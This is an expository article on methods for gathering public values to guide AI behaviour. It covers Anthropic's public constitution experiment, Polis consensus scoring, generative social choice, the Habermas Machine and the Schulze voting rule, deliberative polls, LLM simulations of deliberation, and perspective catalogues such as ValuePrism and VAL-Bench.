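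The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a particularly large difference for disability. Anthropic calls the overall difference in bias clear but small. There was only one model for each constitution, so a second attempt might not show the same pattern.

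Raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. Either way, a 22-point gap means raters would prefer one model to the other only about 53% of the time.

On OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions, the model trained on the public's rules resembled the American public slightly less than the other model did. Its scores were two to three percentage points lower for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A person can have strong views on abortion and still want a chatbot not to take a side. Matching people's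 opinions and following their rules are therefore different aims, and a model that does better on one may do worse on the other.

The public model was more willing to answer factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the staff-trained model refused to answer.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model obeys its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows each principle. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to use the same prompts for both models, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A rule about disability, for example, can't affect training much if it applies to few of the prompts. The constitution also doesn't rank its principles, so the model has to settle any conflict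 between them, such as between being as helpful as possible and not encouraging unlawful acts.

### How much depends on moderators and software

The moderators probably had more influence on the constitution than any single voter, because they decided which statements people could vote on. Moderators commonly have this role in Polis consultations. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 consultations and found that moderators had rejected about 45% of all submitted statements. A few very large consultations account for much of that figure, and the share was lower in most others. Moderators in the Anthropic experiment rejected a larger share, though much of what they removed was repetition or spam.

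The blanks in the table are also not random, because the formula Polis uses to choose the next statement favors new statements, popular ones and those that separate people on the map. Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten "agree" votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes if they are equally far from the center of the map. So if the first few readers dislike a statement, few others may see it.

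In the Anthropic experiment, vote counts differed widely even between statements with similar support. An opening statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights received 953 votes, and about 59% of voters agreed with it. An opposing opening statement, that the AI should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare, received only 131 votes, and about 57% agreed. The second percentage has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points.

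Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to filling in missing votes at all, because this attributes to people views they never expressed. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means can put a person in a group whose center is far from that person's views. The consensus formula counts only real votes, but the filled-in votes affect who belongs to which group, and the score depends on the groups.

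The groups Polis reports depend partly on the order of events, because it recalculates the map as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number in only 70 of 112 consultations. In most of the others, he found more groups than Polis had reported. He claims that the votes don't determine the number of groups, but doesn't claim that his counts are more accurate.

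The number of groups can change which statements win. Statement B from the example above has 70% support in both groups. If a new statement C has 95% support among the 800 and 50% among the 200, B wins narrowly, by 0.49 to 0.47. But if the algorithm divides the 800 into two groups of 400 with identical views on both statements, C wins by 0.45 to 0.34. Nobody has changed their vote, but the views of the 800 now count twice in the product.

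Huang and colleagues published their data and calculations, so other researchers can test how much the constitution would change with a different grouping. Polis's finding of two groups is weak evidence about the American public, because its selection procedure cannot choose fewer than two.

### The disagreements that a consensus list deletes

The constitution included neither of the statements about liberty and the common good. Anthropic attributes this to a lack of consensus across the opinion groups, but the groups hardly differed. Support for putting the common good first was 57% in one group and 62% in the other, and support for putting liberty first was 56% and 58%. Each group was divided internally. The consensus score is low whether people disagree within groups or between them, so a low score doesn't show which kind of disagreement is present.

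It is also odd that majorities supported both statements. Some voters may have seen merit in each, and few people voted on the second one. People in surveys also tend to agree with statements they are shown, and this may happen on Polis too. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement.

Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. That seems too optimistic, because people agree most easily on vague statements. The constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would object to these principles, but people who disagree about what a chatbot should do could each cite them in support of their own view. The researchers note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

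*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the experiment as a step toward more democratic alignment, but objects that it still involves a kind of majority rule. That objection is only partly right, because a rule needed about 85% support in both groups, so either group could block it. But this protects only minorities that the algorithm identifies as a group. If 10% of people object to a rule and are spread evenly across both groups, the rule still scores about 0.81 and easily qualifies.

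A developer who sees only the constitution also can't tell which questions were contested. For example, it has no principle on whether liberty or the common good should come first, which could mean either that the public was split or that nobody raised the subject. Publishing the rejected statements with their votes, as this team did, at least preserves that information.

### Representing groups in proportion to their size

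Researchers can select a short list of statements, or *slate*, that includes the view of each sizable group, instead of looking for statements that everyone accepts. In the example with 800 and 200 people, a slate of five statements has one place for every 200 people. If the members of each group agree with one another, the larger group gets four statements and the smaller one gets one, even if the two groups agree on nothing. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice, the mathematical theory of voting, than by one from Polis.

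Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combine this idea with language models, so that the slate can include statements that no participant wrote. Their procedure needs a model to do two things. It has to predict how well any statement would capture a given person's view, and it has to write statements that a group of people would rate highly. For n people and a slate of k statements, the procedure works as follows:

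1. The model looks for a statement that n/k people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. That statement joins the slate, and the n/k people who like it best leave the pool.
3. The process repeats with everyone who is left until the slate is full.

Fish and colleagues prove that if the model's answers are perfect, the result satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*. This means the n people can be assigned to the k statements in equal numbers so that no large, united group is ignored. A group is ignored if it has at least n/k members and, for some rating θ, they would all rate some other statement at least θ but all rate their assigned statements below θ.

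They tried the procedure on abortion policy in August 2024. 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population by gender and 2020 vote, explained their views in writing. The procedure then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn these answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship.

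Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view, on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Eighty-four people rated their assigned statement "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one rated it below "well".

This is an impressive result for five short statements, but the voting procedure only partly explains it. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the written answers and asked it for five statements, and 78 people gave that slate one of the top two ratings. The procedure's advantage is clearer in the search for ignored groups. At most five people assigned statements from the procedure's slate would all have given a statement from the simpler slate a particular rating that none of them gave their assigned one. In the reverse comparison, the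 largest such group had nine people. Both numbers are well below the 20 that would break the rule, but each slate was compared only with the five statements on the other, so a different statement might have revealed a larger group.

The mathematical guarantee also assumes perfect predictions, but the model's predicted ratings were off by almost one level on average. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the proof to imperfect models. The guarantee weakens by twice the allowed error in the predicted ratings, plus an allowance for generated statements that fall short of the best possible one. The sequel also covers cases where some statements use up more of a total limit than others, which could be useful when there is a word limit, for instance.

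Grossi is cautious about using language models for this purpose, because nobody can retrace the computation and justify the outcome to a citizen who doubts it. As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on both the slate and statements they wrote themselves, and that organizers adopt the slate only if the votes reveal no ignored group. This would catch a bad slate even if the model were biased, as long as some participant had written the missing view.

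A slate keeps much of the disagreement that a consensus list leaves out. It also shows roughly how common each view is, because each statement represents an equal share of people. This would suit a chatbot designed for Overton pluralism, which has to present the range of reasonable views on a topic such as abortion. A slate is less useful as a constitution, since a model can't follow a pro-choice rule and a pro-life rule in the same reply. Groups smaller than n/k aren't guaranteed a statement on the slate.

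### Later rounds and Anthropic's current rules

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) presents the constitution experiment as one of its "Alignment Assemblies", a series of attempts to let the public shape AI development. It has since begun to survey people outside the United States too. In its Global Dialogues, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI, write responses in their own words and vote on other people's responses. These surveys can show whether an idea is popular in many parts of the world, but most samples from single countries are too small to be reliable.

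CIP repeats the exercise with new participants, which matters because values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports a simulation of people who rely on AI assistants. It found that assistants with an outdated picture of their users' values can hinder those values from adapting when circumstances change. OpenAI has also collected public input on how its models should behave.

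The 2023 votes seem to have had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding a principle from the experiment about respect for disability rights. In January 2026, it published a new and much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. The announcement mentions feedback from outside experts but no public vote, so the 1,002 participants probably influenced that document only indirectly, if at all.

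## The Habermas Machine and records of deliberation

The people who voted on Anthropic's public constitution never discussed the proposed rules, so their votes don't show which opinions they would have kept after discussing them. A deliberation record can show this, because it stores people's reasons, the replies they received and any changes of mind. A poll, by contrast, records the same answer from someone who still opposes a new nuclear plant after hearing the best case for it and someone who opposes it but has never heard that case.

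### How far opinions move in a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random sample, then bring the participants together, usually for a long weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that experts with opposing views have checked. They discuss proposals in small moderated groups and put questions to panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the original questionnaire again in private. Organizers don't ask the group to agree on a recommendation, as they would in a citizens' assembly.

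*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Two of the most contested proposals concerned refugees and DACA, a program that protects people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children.

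| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who favored admitting fewer refugees | 65% | 34% |
| Democrats who opposed admitting fewer refugees | 58% | 75% |
| Republicans who favored continuing DACA | 36% | 61% |
| Democrats who favored continuing DACA | 89% | 95% |

Support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 37% to 22% in the whole sample, according to *This is Proof* (2019), a report from the event in Ms. magazine. A model that perfectly matched the first survey would therefore have been 15 points away from the participants' considered view, and 31 points away from the Republicans'.

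Other opinions barely changed. After discussing the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, Republicans liked it slightly less, and the two parties ended a little further apart.

People often change their answers between surveys anyway, and someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move toward the middle. The researchers therefore also surveyed 844 people who did not attend, whose answers changed very little. This makes the weekend the most likely cause of the large shifts. Discussion seems to have been important, since Fishkin and colleagues note that people in earlier deliberative polls who only received information changed their minds little or not at all.

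### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A deliberative poll measures changes of opinion, but it doesn't produce a text that the participants can all accept. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for this purpose and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

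1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule, and shows the group the most successful candidates.
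5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

The model in the third step is a *personalized reward model*. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it also takes the person's written opinion into account, so a statement can score well for one member and badly for another. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reports that DeepMind trained it on rankings from real participants, which it first broke up into pairs. If a person's scores for statements a and b are s_a and s_b, the model puts the probability that the person prefers a at

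P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

### Voting cycles and the Schulze method

Once the system has everyone's ranking, it has to pick a winner, but majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank statements A, B and C as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
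| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the group's three members prefer statement A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever statement the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

Markus Schulze's method deals with such cycles by comparing chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C, and its strength is the margin of its weakest victory. The strength of x over y is that of the strongest chain from x to y:

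S(x, y) = max over chains from x to y of (the smallest margin in the chain)

A statement wins if its strength over each other statement is at least as great as that statement's strength over it. In the three-voter example, every victory has a margin of one vote, so all three statements tie and the group needs a tie-breaker. The rule is more useful when some majorities are larger than others. Suppose four people share the first voter's ranking, two share the second's and three share the third's.

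| Victory | Votes | Margin | Strongest chain in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7–2 | 5 | B to C to A, strength 1 |
| B over C | 6–3 | 3 | C to A to B, strength 1 |
| C over A | 5–4 | 1 | A to B to C, strength 3 |

A wins because the chain from A to C is stronger than C's one-vote majority over A. In effect, the method disregards the narrowest majority in the cycle. If there is no cycle and one statement beats every other head-to-head, that statement always wins.

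Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which similar statements don't split the vote, because a language model can easily write several versions of the same idea. Suppose five of nine people prefer idea A to idea B, but the model has written two versions of A, which get three and two first choices. B would win a simple vote with four. Under the Schulze method, both versions of A beat B by 5–4.

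The result can still depend on which statements the model writes. Without B, C would have beaten A in the nine-person example. *Split Cycle* (2020) shows that the method does not fully protect elections from "spoilers", losing options whose presence changes the winner. Ties are another problem in small groups. When five people's rankings of three statements form a cycle, at least two of the victories have a margin of only one vote, so there is always a tie for first place.

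### What changed in the groups

Tessler and colleagues' experiments had 5,734 participants in total, all adults living in the United Kingdom. One experiment compared the machine with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six, randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator, and offered mediators a bonus for statements that the others liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though not significantly better at including the minority's view.

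The machine's lead was modest, and the people it was compared with had instructions but were not professional mediators. Its speed may matter more in practice, since it wrote statements in seconds while people took several minutes.

To measure division, the researchers asked participants before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They scored each group's agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person in a group of five switching from the minority to the majority on one of every five questions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous results rose from 23% to 39%.

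Group agreement did not change when 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator. However, opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to the AI.

Participants also preferred statements revised in response to their critiques, choosing them over the initial ones about two thirds of the time. In a separate test, groups preferred revised statements from a version of the system that had seen their critiques to those from a version that hadn't, so the preference wasn't just for the most recent statement.

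Tessler and colleagues also analyzed how much each statement leaned toward each side. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Participants' own opinions nevertheless moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

Most participants came from an online recruitment site. For a final test, the researchers recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. As a group, they matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions.

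| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, which most citizens' assemblies include. Even if the 200 participants were a true random sample, the margin of error for a share near 50% would be about seven points, so the assembly doesn't establish that a majority of the British public would support easier asylum after deliberation.

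### Which results are predictions

The rise in agreement and the preference for the machine over human mediators are effects on its users. In the third and fourth steps, the machine predicts how each person will rank the statements and, from those rankings, which statement will win the election. Researchers can check these predictions because participants later rank the statements themselves.

The LessWrong explainer describes such a check from the paper's supplement, which compared the researchers' reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model with no special training for the task. Both predicted individual and group rankings better than chance, and the smaller trained model was clearly more accurate. This is evidence that a model can predict a collective value judgement, in the sense of a voting result. But the model was given every voter's opinion on the question and only had to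 predict their reactions to a few machine-written statements. It did not predict what the group would think after deliberating, or what people outside the group would think.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, attributes most of the system's success in producing statements that people endorse to the simulated election. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found no clear benefit from increasing the number of candidate statements in a similar system from one to 50. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the second system used a small general-purpose model to write its statements, and the test measured how well a statement suited the member it suited least.

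Accuracy also has to be similar for everyone. The essay warns that a reward model may misread people who struggle to express their views or write in nonstandard English, which would be like giving some voters a confusing ballot. In DeepMind's procedure, people can correct such mistakes when they rank the statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents rank the statements for their users and the Schulze method picks a winner. Users can edit the opinion that their agent represents, but if the agent misjudges how its user would rank the statements, the mistaken ranking is counted uncorrected.

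### What an endorsed statement leaves open

People can endorse a statement without sharing the values behind it. In an example from the paper's supplement, a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The machine's winning statement was against it and included a proposal nobody in the group had made, that the government find ways to raise turnout without coercion. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fines for people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed. One of the four could have been defending personal liberty while another thought fines don't work. A developer who used the final statement as training data would learn which policy the group preferred, but could easily attribute the wrong value to the participants.

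Tessler and colleagues accept that differences may persist after deliberation, and say that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes the outcome of the discussion, including any remaining disagreement. Their surveys support this reading. In 60% of cases, participants said that their view had not changed, but in 67% they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants must have preferred the group's wording while saying that their view had not changed.

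Scaling up the method is also difficult. The experiments used groups of up to five, and a statement that satisfies a thousand people might be too bland to be useful. The essay proposes working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then merge these statements in clusters of ten, and combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the result of every stage.

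This could distort the outcome if each stage favors the majority. Suppose 25 people meet in five groups of five. A proposal has three supporters in each of three groups and none in the other two. It has a majority in most of the groups, but only nine of the 25 people support it. Recording in each statement how many people hold each view would reduce this problem.

A mediator could also push opinion in a particular direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further toward one side also moved further toward that side, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but the test can only detect a bias that varies from group to group, so it would not detect a model nudging every group equally. The shifts in the citizens' assembly at least don't all suit one political camp, since support rose for both national pride and easier asylum.

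The participants never speak to one another, which protects them from social pressure but removes much of what usually happens in a discussion. The machine's data therefore contain opinions and critiques of a shared text, but no direct replies between people. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the research, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

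### Open deliberation data

DeepMind has published the questions and participants' data. The tables are in Parquet, a compact file format, with separate files for comparisons between statements, final rankings, ratings of positions and survey responses. A researcher has to combine several of these files to connect a person's change of mind with the reasons they gave.

Other researchers have reused the data. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) converts part of the citizens' assembly into 174 small tables, each showing which of a group's five opinions its five members approved. The public version leaves out political leaning, so users can't tell whether a statement appealed to both left and right. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures the ambiguity of about 70 group statements on each of eight topics, which could help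 separate real agreement from vague wording.

Datasets from other deliberations have different gaps. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers released individual answers from the first survey but only overall results from the later ones, so the data don't show which people changed their minds. DeliData contains group conversations about a reasoning task, along with the members' answers. It is useful for studying how groups reach agreement, but not their values.

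The measured rate of consensus depends on how researchers count it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) examines 100 DeliData groups. By DeliData's own tracking of members' answers, 24% of the groups reached full consensus. The figure is 52% if only submitted answers count, and 57% if members who never posted a message are left out.

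### Testing models against real deliberations

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the Shin-Kori poll. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated respondents using real participants' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated respondents answered the first survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

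| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction, while the real participants favored resuming it. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly, without a simulated identity, every one correctly answered that the panel had recommended resumption.

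The real discussions did reduce the share of undecided participants, from 36% to 3%, which these percentages don't show. Those who made up their minds split between the two sides in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. A prediction that assumed this split and used only the first survey would have been at a total variation distance of about 0.04 from the final result. The models' distances ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 when "undecided" was an option.

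Jang and colleagues also ran the simulation without interaction, so each simulated respondent saw only its own earlier remarks. The final shares were within nine points of those in the debates. In another test, they showed GPT-6-sol's simulated respondents an argument against their position. Only 18% switched sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's, compared with 75% when it had no label and 93% when it was labeled as their own previous remark. Most of the movement in these apparent deliberations did not come from respondents' arguments influencing one another.

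The simulation was much less detailed than the real event, which included three days of discussion with experts and moderators. Each simulated respondent was also based on only five facts about a person. A more detailed simulation might do better, but to be useful it would have to beat the simple forecast from the first survey.

Models have done better at predicting opinions that people already hold. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained models on Brazilians' preferences among policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of participants gave a more accurate estimate of everyone's preferences than the sample alone. The participants didn't deliberate, so the study provides no evidence about how deliberation would change their opinions.

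Real people's conversations with chatbots offer another way to anticipate the results of deliberation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models about either policy proposals or travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room. After about ten minutes of conversation on the issue, average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls. Conversations about travel had no such effect.

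However, the chatbot conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, while the deliberative polls reduced it by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. A forecast based on chatbot conversations might therefore get the direction of the overall shift right but overestimate how divided people would be after talking to one another.

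## ValuePrism and other catalogues of perspectives

Deliberation records contain people's reasons, but they cover few questions because a group has to discuss each one. A perspective catalogue can cover thousands, though it seldom shows how many people hold each view.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ValuePrism, which links about 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 situations. People had typed these situations into Delphi, an earlier AI system that judged whether actions were right or wrong. The researchers started with 1.3 million entries and filtered out those that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. The remaining situations still reflect how people test an AI system's moral judgment. For example, 732 concern stealing bread out of hunger, and 68 concern killing a bear.

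OpenAI's GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, about seven in total on average. A value is a good or ideal that people pursue, a right is a claim that someone has against others, and a duty is an obligation. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and indicated whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Generating the whole list cost $1,044, and paying people to check a tenth of the situations cost $4,680.

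### One situation from start to finish

One of the situations is lying to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being in favor of it. Sorensen and colleagues turned entries like these into training tasks for a much smaller model, Kaleido, whose main version has three billion parameters.

| Task | Kaleido receives the situation and | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
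| Generation | Nothing else | "Honesty" or "Friend's well-being" |
| Relevance | "Honesty" | Yes |
| Relevance | "Economic well-being" | No |
| Direction | "Honesty" | Opposes |
| Direction | "Friend's well-being" | Supports |
| Explanation | "Honesty" | The truth may be better even if it hurts |

The irrelevant examples are considerations that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. When someone enters a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidate considerations. The software drops those with low relevance scores and those that nearly repeat another, leaving about eight.

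The researchers also tried adding up the results to get a verdict on an action a:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

R is the relevance of consideration v, and V(v | a) is its direction, which we can suppose runs from −1 (opposes) to 1 (supports). If honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −0.8, and the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a direction of 0.7, the total is −0.72 + 0.56 = −0.16, slightly against the lie. If the list also contains the friend's happiness, with the same scores as well-being, the total rises to 0.40, in favor of the lie. This is the category-splitting problem again, and it is why removing near-duplicates is so important.

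### Checking the list with people

Three crowdworkers checked each entry in the sample. 91% of the entries were rated good by all three, and 87% had a stated direction that all three accepted. The workers only had to decide whether a consideration was reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. They could also add anything missing, and did so 0.35% of the time.

In a second study, Sorensen and colleagues recruited about 600 Americans from varied backgrounds to judge 683 entries for 100 situations. Participants personally agreed with 81% of the entries, but they reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, far more often than in the first study. Many of these reports had little content, such as "Yes" or "do what is correct", so the 30% figure probably overstates the gaps. The first study's figure probably understates them, since paid workers save time by leaving an optional box empty.

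The researchers ran this study to find out whose values GPT-4 had left out. They ran 32 statistical tests for differences between demographic groups. Two found a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the tests compared each group's average rate of agreement over all the entries, and these averages can be equal even if liberals agree more with some entries and conservatives with others. There are signs of this in individual entries. For example, eight of nine conservatives agreed that personal responsibility is a reason against giving people things for free, compared with four of 16 liberals. The researchers picked out such entries because they were extreme, so chance may have exaggerated the gap.

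Agreement also varied widely between entries, though the catalogue doesn't show this. Everyone agreed that a duty to uphold company policy could be relevant to firing an employee, but only 8% agreed that a duty of gratitude is a reason to tip a landlord.

Kaleido's relevance score does not fill this gap. The model was trained to predict whether GPT-4 would list a consideration, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the share of people who found a consideration relevant.

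Raters preferred the lists from Kaleido's largest version to GPT-4's lists 58% of the time, but their judgements of completeness depended heavily on list length. A setting that produced 11 entries per situation beat GPT-4's seven on coverage in 86% of comparisons, while a setting that produced five won 27%.

### The same question in four catalogues

Other catalogues take their material from public arguments. The table shows how four of them could present the debate about sweatshops. Only the last row paraphrases a real entry; the others are invented to show the format.

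| Catalogue | Entry |
|---|---|
| ValuePrism | Situation: buying clothes made in a sweatshop. Right to fair wages: opposes. Affordability: supports. |
| Kialo | Thesis: sweatshops do more good than harm. For: they pay better than farm work. Against: the buildings are unsafe. |
| Argument map | The claim about pay leads to a further question about what local farm workers earn, with wage statistics attached. |
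| VAL-Bench | One prompt asks why sweatshops are a net negative for workers. The other asks why they are a necessary part of economic development. |

Kialo is a website where users build a debate as a tree, adding short arguments for and against a thesis and then for and against each other's arguments. BERDS, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a search system finds documents that cover all the listed perspectives on a contested question. Its questions and perspectives come from debate sites and surveys.

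Kialo's arguments are clearly organized, but *PerSpectra*, a benchmark from 2026, argues that they are too concise and don't resemble ordinary discussion. It combines 762 human-written stances on 100 topics from Kialo with posts from Reddit. A language model wrote the benchmark's 3,810 arguments by expanding each stance into three or four sentences in the style of a related post.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) built *VAL-Bench* from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism". They used a language model to discard sections that did not describe a real public disagreement, then to turn each remaining section into a pair of opposing prompts that begin "Explain why". This produced 114,745 pairs, on subjects from the legal rights of fetuses to the quality of movie remasters.

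The pairs test whether a model keeps the same position when a user asks it to argue each side. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 69 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Refusing both requests counts as perfect consistency, and the Claude model did that for 15% of the pairs. Gupta and colleagues regard arguing both sides as a failure, but a student preparing for a debate would want a model to do it, and so would a developer aiming for steerable pluralism. VAL-Bench's prompts could be used to test for either behavior, but a model earns a higher score only for consistency.

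### The dispute over argument maps

The most detailed of these catalogues are the argument maps of the Society Library, a nonprofit that Jamie Joyce runs. Its staff mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. They extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 sources, including seismic safety hearings and activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, or roughly 80 minutes per entry, and the map was unfinished when the grant ran out.

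The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that projects of this kind are doomed. Jamie Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, quotes and answers his main objections:

- Real arguments are too complicated to map. Even the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy raises questions about how much they hurt it, what would have happened otherwise and how to weigh wealth against civil rights. Joyce replies that a good map gives each of these questions its own place, with its own evidence and counterarguments.
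- A map that includes all of this is unwieldy, and most people can follow an argument without one. Joyce answers that nobody can hold a thousand linked claims in mind, which is also why people write things down.
- Few people want to argue more logically, so hardly anyone will use the maps. Joyce agrees that people arguing on Twitter won't. The intended readers are outsiders who need to understand a dispute, such as a city council member who has to vote on it.

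Joyce's last reply is convincing, because a reference work can be valuable even if the people in the dispute never open it. Joyce also concedes that maps don't resolve disagreements about how to frame an issue. It is less clear whether maps improve decisions. Joyce names organizations that have asked for them, including OpenAI's policy team, but doesn't compare people who used a map with people who read an ordinary briefing. The cost objection is weaker now, since Joyce reports that the Society Library uses AI to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one.

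One use Joyce suggests is helping an AI lab find out which of eleven positions on AI development its users want as its policy. A map could present all eleven and the evidence for each, but the lab would still have to ask its users which one they prefer, because a position with 500 entries could have very few supporters.

### Why a list cannot supply the shares

Suppose a catalogue lists two views on a question. In one country, 90% of people hold the first view and 10% hold the second, while in another country the population is evenly split. The catalogue describes both countries correctly, which is enough for Overton pluralism in either. For distributional pluralism, the model would have to give the first view 90% of the time in one country and 50% in the other, and the catalogue doesn't include these percentages.

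Guessing that k views have equal shares can be wrong by a total variation distance of up to 1 − 1/k, which is 0.83 for six views. The error is largest when everyone holds the same view.

Researchers therefore need to measure the two aims separately. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does this for book reviews, measuring Overton pluralism by the share of topics in people's reviews that appear at least once in the models' reviews, and distributional pluralism by how closely the topic frequencies match. Telling a model to write as different people improved both scores, but GPT-4 still covered only about 63% of the topics. All models covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives than of single topics.

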